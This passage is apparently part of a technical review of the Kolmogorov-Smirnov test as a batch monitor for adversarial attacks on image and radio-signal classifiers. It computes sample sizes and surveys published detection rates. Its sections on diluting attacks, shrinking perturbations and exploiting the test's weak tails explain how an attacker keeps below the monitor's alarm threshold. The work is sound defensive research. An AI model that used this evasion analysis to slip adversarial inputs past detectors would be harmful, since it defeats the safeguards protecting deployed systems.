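where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the sum stops when the second number exceeds 2n. With n = 5 and k = 3, this gives 90/252 again. With 15 values a side, the smallest gap that raises an alarm at the 5% level is 8/15, or 0.53, while the large-sample formula gives 0.50.

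### How much data a given gap needs

From here on, D on its own means the gap between the two true distributions, which the observed gap estimates. In *The Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test for Goodness of Fit*, Massey (1951) worked out how much data a one-sample test needs to detect a given gap. The same reasoning works for two samples.

Suppose the two true distribution functions are furthest apart at t*, where the gap between them is D. The gap between the two empirical distribution functions at t* is D on average, and is above D about as often as below. If D equals the threshold, the gap at t* is therefore large enough to raise an alarm about half the time. The test uses the largest gap anywhere, which is at least as large as the gap at t*, so the probability of an alarm is about a half or higher.

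For equal samples of n values, the threshold is c(α) · √(2/n). Setting this equal to D gives

n = 2c(α)²/D² = ln(2/α)/D²

which is about 3.7/D² at α = 0.05. By this rule, a gap of 0.1 needs about 370 inputs a side, and a gap of 0.01 needs about 37,000. For a gap of 0.2 the rule gives 93, about twice the 47 that Massey calculated for the one-sample test, where only one staircase varies.

A monitor that misses half of all attacks isn't much use, though. The observed gap at t* has a standard deviation of at most ½ · √((n + m)/(nm)). If we approximate its distribution by a bell curve, as Massey did, we can work out how much more data the defender needs for 90% power:

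| α | c(α) | Threshold with 1,000 inputs a side | Inputs a side for at least 50% power | Inputs a side for at least 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.358 | 0.061 | 3.7/D² | 8.0/D² |
| 0.01 | 1.628 | 0.073 | 5.3/D² | 10.3/D² |
| 0.001 | 1.949 | 0.087 | 7.6/D² | 13.4/D² |

A guarantee that doesn't rely on the bell curve requires more inputs. Underwood and Paillusson (2024), in *One and two sample Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz-Massart type inequalities for differing underlying distributions*, extended the DKW inequality to limit how far the observed gap strays from the true one when the distributions differ. Applying their two-sample bound at α = 0.05 gives about 16/D² inputs a side for 90% power, twice the figure in the table. They suspect that a tighter inequality exists.

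All these figures are conservative. Massey called the lower bound on power "poor" and expected the real power to be much larger. The derivation counts only alarms at t*, but when two distributions are far apart over a wide range of values, the gap between the staircases can cross the threshold at many other points. The rule is most accurate when the distributions separate only in a narrow range near the median.

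This also means that D alone does not determine the power. Birnbaum (1953), in *On the Power of a One-Sided Test of Fit*, derived upper and lower bounds on power for a given largest gap. According to *On the Asymptotic Efficiency of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test* (1965), there was no general way to compute the test's power, only a lower bound on it. A defender who has examples of the attack can instead estimate the power by drawing many batches and finding what fraction trigger an alarm.

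When the data contain ties, as pixel values do, the defender may prefer the permutation version of the test, which needs its own analysis. *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* (Maillard and Saumard, 2026) proves bounds on the power of permutation tests at finite sample sizes, with the two-sample KS test as one example.

### A larger reference sample helps only up to a point

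Trusted data are often easier to collect than a large batch, since the defender can gather them in advance. If the reference sample is r times as large as the batch, the batch needs about 1.84 · (1 + 1/r)/D² inputs for an even chance of detecting a gap of D at α = 0.05. For a gap of 0.1, that is about 370 inputs if the two samples are the same size, about 200 if the reference sample is ten times as large, and about 185 if the reference sample is unlimited.

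The batch size therefore limits how low the threshold can go, however much reference data there is. With a batch of 100, the threshold can't fall below 0.136.

*Some notes on biasedness and unbiasedness of two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* (2011) proves that the test can be biased when the sample sizes differ, meaning that it raises an alarm less often for some shifted distributions than for clean data. In one example, a test at the 5% level has a power of 4.5%. The effect is small, but it shows that a shift does not always make an alarm more likely.

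### Diluting an attack

So far, D has been the distance for the whole batch. An attacker can reduce D by mixing adversarial examples with ordinary inputs, or by being one user among many.

Suppose a share π of the incoming inputs are adversarial and the rest follow the reference distribution F. Let A be the distribution function of the monitored statistic for attacked inputs alone. The incoming data then have the distribution function

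G(t) = (1 − π) · F(t) + π · A(t)

Subtracting this from F(t) leaves π · (F(t) − A(t)). Taking the largest absolute value over all t gives

D = π · Dₐ

where Dₐ is the KS distance when every input is attacked. This is an exact result, and it needs no assumption about the type of attack.

The required sample size depends on 1/D², so diluting the attack tenfold makes it a hundred times more expensive to detect. For an attack with Dₐ = 0.5, the 3.7/D² rule gives:

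| Adversarial share (π) | D | Inputs a side for about even odds | Adversarial examples in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 15 | 15 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 59 | 30 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 1,500 | 150 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 150,000 | 1,500 |

The last column matters most for security. An attacker who sends only adversarial examples has about an even chance of being detected after 15 of them. If only one input in a hundred is adversarial, 1,500 adversarial examples reach the model before the chance of detection is about even. If the defender monitors ten softmax outputs with a Bonferroni correction, the 150,000 inputs in the table rise to about 240,000.

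We can also fix the batch size and calculate what share of the batch must be adversarial for the expected gap to reach the threshold. With 1,000 inputs in each sample and Dₐ = 0.5, that share is about 12%, or 120 inputs. With 10,000 in each, it is 3.8%, or 380 inputs. Larger batches make the test sensitive to smaller shares, but an attacker can hide more adversarial examples in each one.

*On the exact Berk-Jones statistics and their p-value calculation* (Moscovich, Nadler and Spiegelman, 2013) analyses the same kind of mixture, called rare contamination. In its example with normal distributions, the contaminated values have a mean that is higher by a fixed amount. The sample mean then reveals the contamination only if the contaminated share of the sample is well above 1/√n. The KS test's threshold also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the test has a similar limit.

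### Small perturbations

An attacker can also reduce D by changing each input less. This helps more when the values of the monitored statistic are spread out, because shifting each value slightly then moves only a few past any given point.

To make this precise, suppose the attack moves the monitored statistic of every input by at most η. Suppose also that the statistic's probability density for clean inputs, the share of values per unit of width, is never more than L. We can then derive a limit on D in three steps:

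1. If a value is at or below t after the attack, it was at or below t + η before it. The share of attacked values at or below t is therefore at most F(t + η).
2. The strip between t and t + η contains at most a share Lη of the clean values, so F(t + η) is at most F(t) + Lη.
3. The same argument in the other direction shows that the share of attacked values at or below t is at least F(t) − Lη.

The two distribution functions therefore differ by at most Lη at every t, so

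D ≤ Lη

This is closely related to a classical inequality. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) lists a bound of (1 + L) times the Lévy distance, which measures how far one curve has to move both sideways and vertically to fit the other. When every value moves by at most η, sideways movement alone is enough, so the 1 can be dropped.

The units don't matter either. On a scale from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, η is 255 times larger and L is 255 times smaller.

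For example, suppose one pixel's brightness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the attack changes it by at most 8/255, a common perturbation size in research on colour photographs. L is then 1, so D is at most 0.031, and the rule of 3.7/D² gives about 3,750 images a side. If the defender tests all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image with the Bonferroni correction, the threshold for each value is stricter. Detecting the change in this pixel then takes about 11,900 images a side, more than the 10,000 in CIFAR-10's official test set.

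Two further details change this estimate in opposite directions. First, D reaches 0.031 only if the attack moves the pixel the same way in every image. If FGSM instead brightens it in half the images and darkens it in the other half, regardless of its original brightness, the two shifts cancel over most of the range. The largest remaining gap is only 0.016, at the ends of the range, where values pile up at pure black and pure white. The defender would then need about 15,000 images in each sample for one test, or 48,000 with the correction.

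On the other hand, FGSM changes nearly all the pixels, and the test raises an alarm if any one of them crosses the threshold. With thousands of altered pixels, one may cross by chance well before any particular pixel is likely to. This helps less when the pixels are strongly correlated, since identical pixels would give only one chance to cross.

If the perturbations are small and only a share π of the inputs is attacked, D is at most πLη. With one image in ten attacked, the single-pixel test would need about 375,000 images in each sample instead of 3,750.

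Some attacks limit the average change instead of the largest one. If such an attack moves the statistic by w on average, D is at most √(2Lw). Gaunt and Li (2022) quote this bound in *Bounding Kolmogorov distances through Wasserstein and related integral probability metrics*.

The square root makes this a much weaker limit. For the evenly spread pixel, an average movement of 0.001 could produce a D of 0.045. An attack could do this by moving the 4.5% of values just above some point t down to t and leaving the rest unchanged. An ordinary attack isn't designed to do this, so its D would probably be far lower.

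### When a tiny change makes a large gap

The bound Lη is useful only if both L and η are small. L can be very large when many inputs have nearly the same value. If a pixel's brightness were spread over a tenth of the range, L would be 10, and a perturbation of 8/255 could produce a D of 0.31. The test would then need about 40 images in each sample instead of 3,750.

The test is most sensitive when a pixel has exactly the same value in many images. Suppose a pixel near the edge of a scanned digit is pure black in 80% of clean images. The density at that value is infinite, so it places no limit on D. If an attack brightens the pixel by even 1/255 in every image, the share of images at pure black falls from 80% to zero, and D is 0.8.

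An attack such as FGSM might brighten a black pixel in only half the images. In the other half, the attack would push the pixel's brightness down, but the pixel would stay black because brightness can't go below zero. D would then be 0.4, which can be detected with about 23 images in each sample, or about 65 after correcting for all 784 pixels. This explains how the border pixels that Carlini and Wagner examined could reveal attacks on MNIST so easily. The size of the perturbation hardly matters here, because the test detects pixels that are no longer exactly zero.

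A defender can accidentally destroy this signal by adding random noise to break ties, as KS(conf) does. If the noise is uniform over a range ten times as wide as the attack's change, a D of 0.8 falls to about 0.08. The noise should therefore be much smaller than any change the defender hopes to detect.

Classifier confidences also cluster. Sun and Lampert note that they are typically far from evenly distributed. If half of a network's confidences were between 0.99 and 1, an attack that lowered each of them by 0.01 could produce a D of 0.5.

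A second reason classifier outputs are an exception is that the attack makes η large. In the linear model described earlier, changing each pixel by 0.1 moved the weighted sum by about 3.9.

Suppose that for clean images of one class, this sum follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. Shifting every sum by 3.9 gives a D of about 0.67, so by the rule, the test needs about 8 images a side. A test on a single pixel whose values are evenly spread, and which moves by only 0.1, would need about 370. This helps explain why a defender might monitor softmax outputs even when the attack barely changes the pixels.

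A large η removes the limit on D but doesn't guarantee a large gap, because rises in some outputs can offset falls in others.

### Why the test is weak in the tails

The KS test applies the same threshold everywhere, but chance gaps are not the same size everywhere. As Moscovich and colleagues explain, the variance of the empirical distribution function at t is

F(t) · (1 − F(t)) / n

Sampling noise in the empirical cumulative distribution is largest at the median and close to zero in the tails, the regions containing the lowest and highest values. The test's single threshold has to be high enough to prevent false alarms from noise near the median, which makes it higher than necessary in the tails.

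With 1,000 inputs in each sample, the threshold at the 5% significance level is a gap of 0.061. This is about 2.7 standard deviations of the observed gap at the median, but 13.6 standard deviations at the 1st percentile.

Suppose 1% of the 1,000 reference inputs have a confidence below 0.3, compared with 5% of the 1,000 inputs in the batch. If the defender had decided in advance to compare only these two shares, the p-value would be about 2 in 10 million. But the gap is only 0.04, so the KS test raises no alarm unless the distributions differ more at some other confidence value. The test gives the same weight to a gap of 0.04 at the median, where it would mean 540 inputs instead of 500 below some value and could easily happen by chance.

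Reeve's version of the DKW inequality gives a separate limit on chance gaps for any chosen range of values, and the limit is smaller in the tails. With 1,000 values, there is at least a 97.5% probability that the staircase never rises more than 0.043 above the true curve. In the range containing the lowest 1% of values, the limit at the same probability is about 0.010.

The test's insensitivity to the tails matters most when an attack is rare but produces extreme values. D cannot exceed the adversarial share π, because Dₐ is at most 1. If 1% of a batch is adversarial, D is at most 0.01, even if every adversarial example has a higher monitored statistic than any input in the reference sample. By the 3.7/D² rule, the defender would need about 37,000 inputs in each sample, although a person looking at the highest values might notice something wrong almost immediately.

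The test also does relatively badly when an attack changes the spread of values without moving their centre. Zhou and colleagues expect attacks to change a classifier's internal features in this way. If the values follow a bell curve and the attack increases their standard deviation by 50%, D is about 0.097, and the rule gives about 390 inputs a side. If the defender knew the values followed a bell curve, directly comparing the two variances would give even odds of detecting the change with about 23 inputs a side.

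This weakness is well known outside machine learning. *Weighted Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* (2012) notes that the tails often matter most, since they contain events such as devastating earthquakes and financial crashes. It proposes a version that is equally sensitive to all parts of the distribution. Moscovich and colleagues study another alternative, designed to detect deviations in the tails. The ordinary KS test is better suited to a shift that moves a large share of the values near the median.

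## How often does it detect standard attacks on image classifiers?

Detection rates depend heavily on which statistic the defender monitors. In the best-known experiment, KS tests on a classifier's softmax outputs flagged 83% of the 1,000-image batches that contained FGSM attacks. A later repeat of the experiment, with the same attack and batch size, ran KS tests on the pixels instead and detected none of the attacks on CIFAR-10.

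The attackers in all these experiments tried only to fool the classifier and ignored the detector.

### FGSM attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The usual baseline comes from Rabanser and colleagues, who trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on each dataset and used FGSM to alter 10%, 50% or 100% of the test images. They compared batches of 10 to 10,000 test images with held-out clean ones by running a KS test on each of the ten softmax outputs, with a Bonferroni correction at α = 0.05.

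They repeated this for five random splits of the data, which gave 30 comparisons at each batch size (two datasets, three shares and five splits). Because they reshuffled the images before splitting them, the alarms can't be due to differences between MNIST's official training and test sets.

They also tried maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between distributions computed from similarities between pairs of points. MMD did best on the 32 numbers from an untrained autoencoder. They ran it only on batches of up to 1,000 images, because it becomes slow with large samples. The table shows the share of adversarial batches that each method detected:

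| Images in the batch | KS tests on softmax outputs | MMD on autoencoder codes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 3% |
| 20 | 27% | 20% |
| 50 | 40% | 27% |
| 100 | 43% | 27% |
| 200 | 53% | 33% |
| 500 | 77% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 90% | not run |

With 30 comparisons in each cell, a difference of a few percentage points means little, but the gap between 83% and 40% is 25 detections against 12. This gap doesn't show that the KS test is better than MMD, because the two methods also differed in which numbers they monitored.

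Some shifts were easier to detect than FGSM and others were harder. With 1,000 images, the same KS tests detected 10% of batches with faint random noise, 40% of those with missing zeros and 87% of those with heavy noise. The description of the attack gives no perturbation size, so it is hard to say how the detection rates for FGSM would change if the attack were weaker or stronger.

### How much the adversarial share matters

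The adversarial rates in the table are averages over the three shares of adversarial images (10%, 50% and 100%), but we can work out a minimum for the 10% share. With 1,000 images, the tests detected 25 of 30 batches. Only 20 of the 30 had a share of 50% or 100%, so the tests must have detected at least five of the ten batches with a 10% share. With 10,000 images, they must have detected at least seven of those ten.

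This implies that FGSM changed the softmax outputs a great deal. If all 10,000 held-out images were the reference sample, the threshold for a batch of 1,000 was about 0.057. Attacking only a tenth of a batch makes D a tenth as large, so a fully attacked batch probably had a D of roughly 0.5 or more for at least one output.

Such large gaps are plausible because the KS test uses only the order of the values. A confident classifier might give some wrong class a probability of one in a million on clean images and one in a thousand on attacked ones. Both probabilities are close to zero, but D is still close to 1 if nearly every attacked image has a higher value than nearly every clean one.

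In the smallest batches, with ten images and ten tests, an alarm requires a gap of about 0.52 between the batch's empirical distribution function and the reference distribution for at least one output. A single adversarial image can shift the batch's function by only 0.1, so the four detections at this size almost certainly came from batches with a higher share of adversarial images.

Rabanser and colleagues also published results for each share, but these pool all ten types of shift, including noise, rotations and missing classes. For KS tests on softmax outputs, the detection rates were:

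| Share of images altered | 10 images | 50 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 24% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 14% | 52% | 53% | 72% | 85% |
| 100% | 26% | 61% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

The detection rates in the 10% row are misleadingly high because two of the ten types of shift include a second shift that doesn't vary with the share of images altered. In one of them, every image in the batch is from a single class, however few the researchers rotated, moved or enlarged. The KS tests detected both types in every batch of 1,000 images. Without them, the rate for batches of that size falls from 54% to about 43% in the 10% row, and from 72% to 65% and 84% to 80% for the larger shares.

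Rabanser and colleagues concluded that a 10% share is hard to detect and might be better suited to outlier detection, which examines inputs one at a time. They were more positive about the higher shares, which the tests detected more than half the time with only 50 images. At α = 0.05, chance alone would trigger an alarm on at most 5% of clean batches, so even a 25% detection rate is well above chance. Their description of rates above 50% as "better than chance" therefore understates the tests' performance.

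### The same attack, seen through pixels

In 2026, a team at Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer, repeated part of this experiment for *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*. They used the same datasets, shares and number of splits. They compared MMD with KS tests on raw pixels and on 32 random projections, but didn't test softmax outputs.

On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 images, neither kind of KS test detected any of the 15 adversarial batches. MMD detected one in 15 (7%), about what false alarms alone would produce. A faster approximation of MMD detected 15%.

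These results are consistent with the earlier 83% because the two teams monitored different statistics. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* explains that FGSM moves images across the classifier's decision boundary but leaves the distribution of each pixel almost unchanged. With 3,072 tests and 1,000 images in each sample, an alarm requires a D of 0.108, but the evenly spread pixel in the earlier example had a D of at most 0.031.

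Random projections mostly don't accumulate FGSM's small changes as a classifier does, even though they also combine many pixels. This is because FGSM chooses the direction of each change based on the classifier's weights, which are unrelated to the projection's random weights.

For a rough calculation, suppose that pixel values vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, and that the attack moves each one up or down by 8/255. A randomly weighted sum of the pixels then shifts by about an eighth of its own standard deviation, up for some images and down for others. This widens the sum's distribution by less than 1% and gives a Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic (D) of about 0.002, well below the 0.085 needed to raise an alarm with 32 projections and 1,000 images in each sample.

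The original KS tests on raw pixels probably missed these attacks too. With 10,000 images, their detection rate averaged over all types of shift was within one percentage point of the new rate. If the old and new results also agree for each type of shift, the 2018 tests almost always failed on adversarial images, and successes on easier shifts raised their average.

MNIST should be easier, since an attack that brightens black border pixels can produce a large gap. The median p-values for the pixel tests in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* stayed above 0.05 at every batch size and share, but they combine MNIST with CIFAR-10, so the tests could still have done well on MNIST. If all five MNIST splits had p-values near zero and all five CIFAR-10 splits had high ones, the median would lie halfway between the two groups and could easily exceed 0.05.

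For other shifts, detection rates clearly differed between the datasets. When batches of 1,000 images contained altered images and lacked some classes, all three methods detected every MNIST batch but only about 60% of the CIFAR-10 batches.

### First digits

Some researchers have looked for properties of an image that respond to attacks more strongly than single pixels do. Zago, Baldissera and colleagues (2021), in *Benford's law*, used the first digits of numbers computed from the image. Benford's law is an empirical pattern found in many collections of real-world numbers, in which the first digit is d with probability

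P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

About 30% of the numbers therefore start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. Pixel values rarely follow this pattern, but the gradient magnitudes of a natural image, which measure how sharply brightness changes at each point, often do.

The method computes the gradient magnitude at every point in the image, counts how often each first digit occurs in the results, and finds the KS distance D between these counts and Benford's law. Under the law, the share of numbers whose first digit is at most d is log₁₀(d + 1). If all nine digits were equally common in an image, the largest gap would be at d = 3, where the share is 60% under the law and 33% in the image, so D would be 0.27.

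Zago and colleagues took 1,000 test images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and attacked them with FGSM and projected gradient descent (PGD). A cut-off on D separated clean from attacked images with 94.7% success when PGD limited the change to each pixel, and 81.8% when it limited the overall size of the change. With Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions, the success rates were 90.2% and 67.0%.

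The difference between the attacks probably arises because the first kind of PGD moves many pixels by exactly the maximum amount. In a flat patch of sky, the gradient magnitudes would then take only a few values, so some first digits would become much too common.

Here the KS distance itself was the detector, but it was applied to one image at a time, with the points in that image as the sample. The usual test compares batches of inputs. The method did not use a p-value. The standard p-value would be unreliable because neighbouring points in an image are not independent and there are only nine possible digits.

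The success rates are probably a little too high, since they come from the cut-off that worked best on the images being studied. Some of the FGSM perturbations were also large, with ε between 0.1 and 0.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even an ε of 0.1 is more than three times the common 8/255.

A defender could turn this into a batch test by monitoring each image's distance from Benford's law. If the success rates give equal weight to clean and attacked images, a rate of 94.7% implies a D of at least 0.89 between the two groups, and 81.8% implies at least 0.64. A batch of a dozen images, all adversarial, would then be enough for about even odds of an alarm. If only one image in ten were adversarial, the defender would need about 460 images in each sample for the first attack and 910 for the second.

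### Benford–Fourier coefficients

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Effective and Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples via Benford-Fourier Coefficients*, applied a related idea to the numbers inside a classifier. They took the M responses x₁, …, x_M of one layer to an image, subtracted their mean, and computed the size of

aₙ = (1/M) · Σ exp(−2πi · n · log₁₀|xₘ|)

for n from 1 to 16. We can picture each response as an arrow of length 1 whose direction depends on the response's logarithm. The size of aₙ is the length of the average arrow. If the directions are evenly spread, the arrows cancel and the average is close to zero. Multiplying every response by the same number turns all the arrows by the same angle, so the result depends on the shape of the distribution of responses and not on their scale.

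For their detector, Ma and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a type of classifier, on these numbers from clean, noisy and attacked images. On CIFAR-10, it scored a randomly chosen attacked image higher than a randomly chosen benign one between 96.9% and 99.6% of the time, depending on which of four attacks they used.

Ma and colleagues used the KS test only to check that the groups of images differed. They ran it separately on each of the 16 numbers from the softmax layer and averaged the p-values. For test images from a small subset of ImageNet, using the VGG-16 network, the average was 1.000 between clean and noisy images, and 0.000 between clean images and those altered by the basic iterative method, a repeated version of FGSM.

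This suggests that attacks change the numbers much more than random noise does, although the comparison included only noisy images that the classifier still labelled correctly. Ma and colleagues also took p-values above 0.05 as proof that two groups had the same distribution, which a p-value can't prove.

One of their other checks is more worrying for a defender who wants to use these numbers in a batch monitor. They collected 365 new photographs of the same eight classes from the web. With a different network, AlexNet, the average p-value between the original and new clean images was also 0.000, so a KS monitor would have raised an alarm without any attack.

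Part of this difference may come from training, because the researchers had fine-tuned the network on the original photographs. The support vector machine still separated attacked from benign versions of the new photographs at least 99% of the time by the same measure. It had been trained on examples of attacks, while a KS test responds to any sufficiently large difference between the distributions it compares.

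### Uncertainty around an image

The third statistic measures how close an image is to a decision boundary. Jaouen and Le Merrer (2018), in *zoNNscan*, proposed sampling many slightly altered copies of an input and calculating how uncertain the classifier is about each one. For C classes with predicted probabilities p₁ to p_C, the uncertainty of one copy is its entropy,

H = −Σ p_c · log_C(p_c)

which is 0 when the classifier is certain and 1 when it considers every class equally likely. The index is the average of H over all the copies.

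They computed the index for 500 ordinary MNIST digits and for the same digits after an FGSM attack, moving each pixel of the copies by at most 0.025. They did this for three networks:

| Network | Average index, clean | Average index, attacked | Smallest possible D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Convolutional | 0.35 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Recurrent | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.29 |

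A two-sample KS test gave a p-value below 0.001 for each network. As in the Benford–Fourier study, the test only checked whether the groups differed, and Jaouen and Le Merrer did not measure how often a monitor would raise an alarm. The p-value alone is a poor guide to the size of the difference, since with 500 images in each group, a D of about 0.12 would be enough to give a p-value that low.

The averages are more informative. Because the index lies between 0 and 1, D must be at least as large as the difference between the two averages, which is listed in the last column of the table. If every incoming image were attacked, differences of this size would give a batch test at least a 50% chance of detecting the attack with about 15 images in each sample for the first two networks and about 45 for the recurrent one.

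Monitoring the index takes a lot of computation. The default setting uses 10,000 copies of each input, so scoring a batch of 500 images requires five million runs of the classifier. This removes the main advantage of a KS test, which is that it needs little computation.

The index is also high for some unaltered inputs. Jaouen and Le Merrer found 182 ordinary digits on which their three networks disagreed. For the convolutional network, these digits had an average index of 0.66, compared with 0.35 for 1,000 ordinary test digits, and the KS test again gave a p-value below 0.001. A batch with unusually many badly written digits could therefore trigger an alarm.

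### Stronger attacks and newer models

Few studies measure how often KS tests detect stronger attacks on modern vision models. Most of the evidence above comes from small images, older networks and FGSM, one of the simplest attacks.

*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) comes closest to a modern test. It covers ImageNet and three networks, including a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The experiments used FGSM and ten-step PGD attacks, and compared batches of 10 to 1,000 images with a reference sample of 49,000. Across these attacks and several other shifts, KS tests on softmax outputs did better than the other existing methods, which included KS tests on the network's internal features and two versions of MMD. A new method that tracks how many predictions exceed a set of confidence thresholds did better still.

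The perturbations in that study were extremely small, with ε between 0.00007 and 0.0005. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the largest is about an eighth of one brightness level in an ordinary digital image. Saving the attacked image in a standard format would round most of the change away, so the attacker would need to feed the unrounded pixel values directly into the network.

ImageNet's 1,000 classes also make attacks harder to detect in small batches. Because the detector tests every softmax output, it requires a p-value below 0.00005 to raise an alarm. For a batch of ten, that means D must be about 0.7 or more for at least one output.

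More recent work on detecting attacks in batches has mostly used tests other than KS. Zhou and colleagues tried five attacks, including AutoAttack, a common benchmark that combines several strong methods, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. They compared their own statistics with versions of MMD, but not with a KS test. Against PGD at ε = 4/255 on CIFAR-10, an existing MMD test on the classifier's internal features detected 83% of batches of 50 when every image was adversarial. When only one image in five was adversarial, it detected 5% of batches, no more than the false alarm rate.

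*A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (2025) also works with groups of images. It averages the internal features of each group and measures the divergence between these averages. It then compares two sets of divergences with a Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether one set tends to have higher values than the other.

The FGSM results don't show whether a KS test would do better or worse against a stronger attack. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes tends to leave the classifier's probability split between two classes, which should lower its confidence and make the batch easier to detect. An attack that continues past that point, as PGD usually does, can make the classifier very confident in the wrong answer. A defender who monitors only the highest softmax output might then see a distribution much like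 that of clean images. Testing all the outputs is more likely to detect the attack, because the probabilities of the other classes may still be unusual.

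## What has it shown on radio signals, network traffic and language models?

The clearest proposal to use the KS test as a defence comes from radio. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller imagined a defender who runs a jammer that listens to nearby transmissions and classifies each signal by its modulation, the method a transmitter uses to encode bits in a radio wave. It jams signals that use BPSK, a simple modulation, because many radio systems use BPSK for the opening of a message and for acknowledgements, and losing these ruins the rest of the communication. The attacker is the transmitter, who alters the BPSK signals slightly so that the jammer's classifier mistakes them for another type. The change must be small enough that the intended receiver can still decode the message.

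One experiment used a convolutional network trained on synthetic signals of four types: BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK and 16QAM, which carry one, two, three and four bits per symbol. Each signal consisted of 1,024 measurements with two numbers each. The network classified 99.9% of clean test signals correctly, but only 48.2% after an FGSM attack with ε = 0.1.

### Two statistics for a radio signal

One monitored statistic was the peak-to-average power ratio, a signal's highest power divided by its average power. The defender can compute it without access to the classifier. Distance from the transmitter should not affect it much, because distance reduces peak and average power in the same proportion.

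The other statistic was the entropy of the classifier's softmax outputs, the measure of uncertainty that zoNNscan also uses.

For each type, Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller compared clean signals with attacked ones, using 50 random signals on each side, then 200, and also all the signals they had. The table gives the p-values for the smaller samples:

| Signal type | Power ratio, 50 signals | Power ratio, 200 signals | Entropy, 50 signals | Entropy, 200 signals |
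|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 0.00003 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.4 × 10⁻²² | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸¹ |
| QPSK | 0.0004 | 0.00006 | 1.8 × 10⁻²² | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶⁸ |
| 8PSK | 0.00007 | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶¹ |
| 16QAM | 0.24 | 0.014 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻²² |

With all the signals, every p-value was below 10⁻¹⁰. At α = 0.05, the test missed the attack only on 16QAM, when it used the power ratio and 50 signals. It did detect that attack with 200 signals. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller suggest that a 16QAM signal needs more than 1,024 measurements to give a good power ratio.

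### How strong is the radio evidence?

In all of these comparisons, FGSM had altered every incoming signal. An attacker who altered only some of them would be much harder to detect. To see how much harder, we can work back from the p-values for 200 signals to the KS distances that produced them. The rule of 3.7/D² then gives the number of signals needed for about an even chance of an alarm if the attacker alters one signal in ten:

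| Signal type | D, power ratio | Signals a side at a 10% share | D, entropy | Signals a side at a 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 0.32 | 3,600 | 0.96 | 400 |
| QPSK | 0.23 | 7,300 | 0.88 | 480 |
| 8PSK | 0.34 | 3,300 | 0.83 | 540 |
| 16QAM | 0.16 | 15,000 | 0.50 | 1,500 |

Entropy would still be practical for a busy receiver, while the power ratio would need thousands of signals of each type.

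The experiment also provides little evidence about false alarms. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller compared clean signals with other clean signals 16 times as a control. Two comparisons gave p-values below 0.05, so a monitor would have raised an alarm on both. One was the 0.02 mentioned earlier, and the other was 0.0044, for the power ratio of 50 BPSK signals. This could easily be bad luck, since 16 clean comparisons have about a 7% chance of producing at least one p-value as low as 0.0044. But a defender would want to see hundreds of clean batches before trusting the false alarm rate.

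Because they misread p-values, they also divided each one by the p-value of the matching control, which they treated as 100%. For 16QAM, they divided the attacked signals' 0.241 by the control's 0.508 and took the result, 47%, as the probability that the two samples shared a distribution. The BPSK control also counted as 100%, although its p-value of 0.0044 was the strongest evidence of a difference in any of the controls. These percentages have no statistical meaning, so it is better to use the raw p-values.

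The test would be harder to run over a real radio channel, because echoes and interference change the signals that reach the classifier. A defender whose reference sample came from clean signals might get false alarms. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller expected the power ratio to work better than the entropy under these conditions, but they did not test the entropy on transmitted signals. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data* (2020), a review of the field, lists both tests among the available defences and says their effectiveness depends on the waveform and the channel.

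### Monitoring a classifier that already has a defence

The same group found that the KS test became weaker when they made the classifier more robust. In *Mitigation of Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Classifiers Utilizing AutoEncoder Pre-training*, Kokalj-Filipovic, Miller and colleagues (2019) first trained the early layers of a network to compress signals and help rebuild them, then reused those layers in the classifier. FGSM attacks did much less damage to this classifier.

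They ran KS tests on the softmax outputs of 50 clean and 50 attacked signals. For an ordinary classifier, the p-values for BPSK, QPSK and 8PSK were all practically zero. For the more robust one, they were 0.02, 0.16 and 0.5, so only the BPSK attack would have raised an alarm at α = 0.05. With all the signals, the test still detected the attack on every type. (The 8PSK result also shows where dividing by the control leads: 0.5 divided by 0.15 appears in the results as a probability of 333%.)

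This makes sense because the test detects an attack by the change it causes in the classifier's outputs, and the defence reduces that change. Some of the attacked signals that the monitor missed were presumably harmless for the same reason. But the attack still lowered the classifier's accuracy somewhat, so a defender who combines the two methods will probably need larger batches.

### A p-value as the definition of a stealthy attack

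An attacker can also use the KS test. Wu, Adermann and colleagues (2023), in *Radio Signal Classification by Adversarially Robust Quantum Machine Learning*, used it to define when an attack on a radio signal is imperceptible. They compared each attacked signal with individual signals from the original dataset and counted the attack as imperceptible if any comparison gave a p-value above 0.05.

By this definition, most attacks were imperceptible. Wu and colleagues attacked a convolutional network that distinguished three types of signal, using PGD perturbations with about 3% of the signal's power. They found that 28% of the attacked signals counted as perceptible. When they attacked a simulated quantum classifier with perturbations of the same power, only 2.4% of the signals did.

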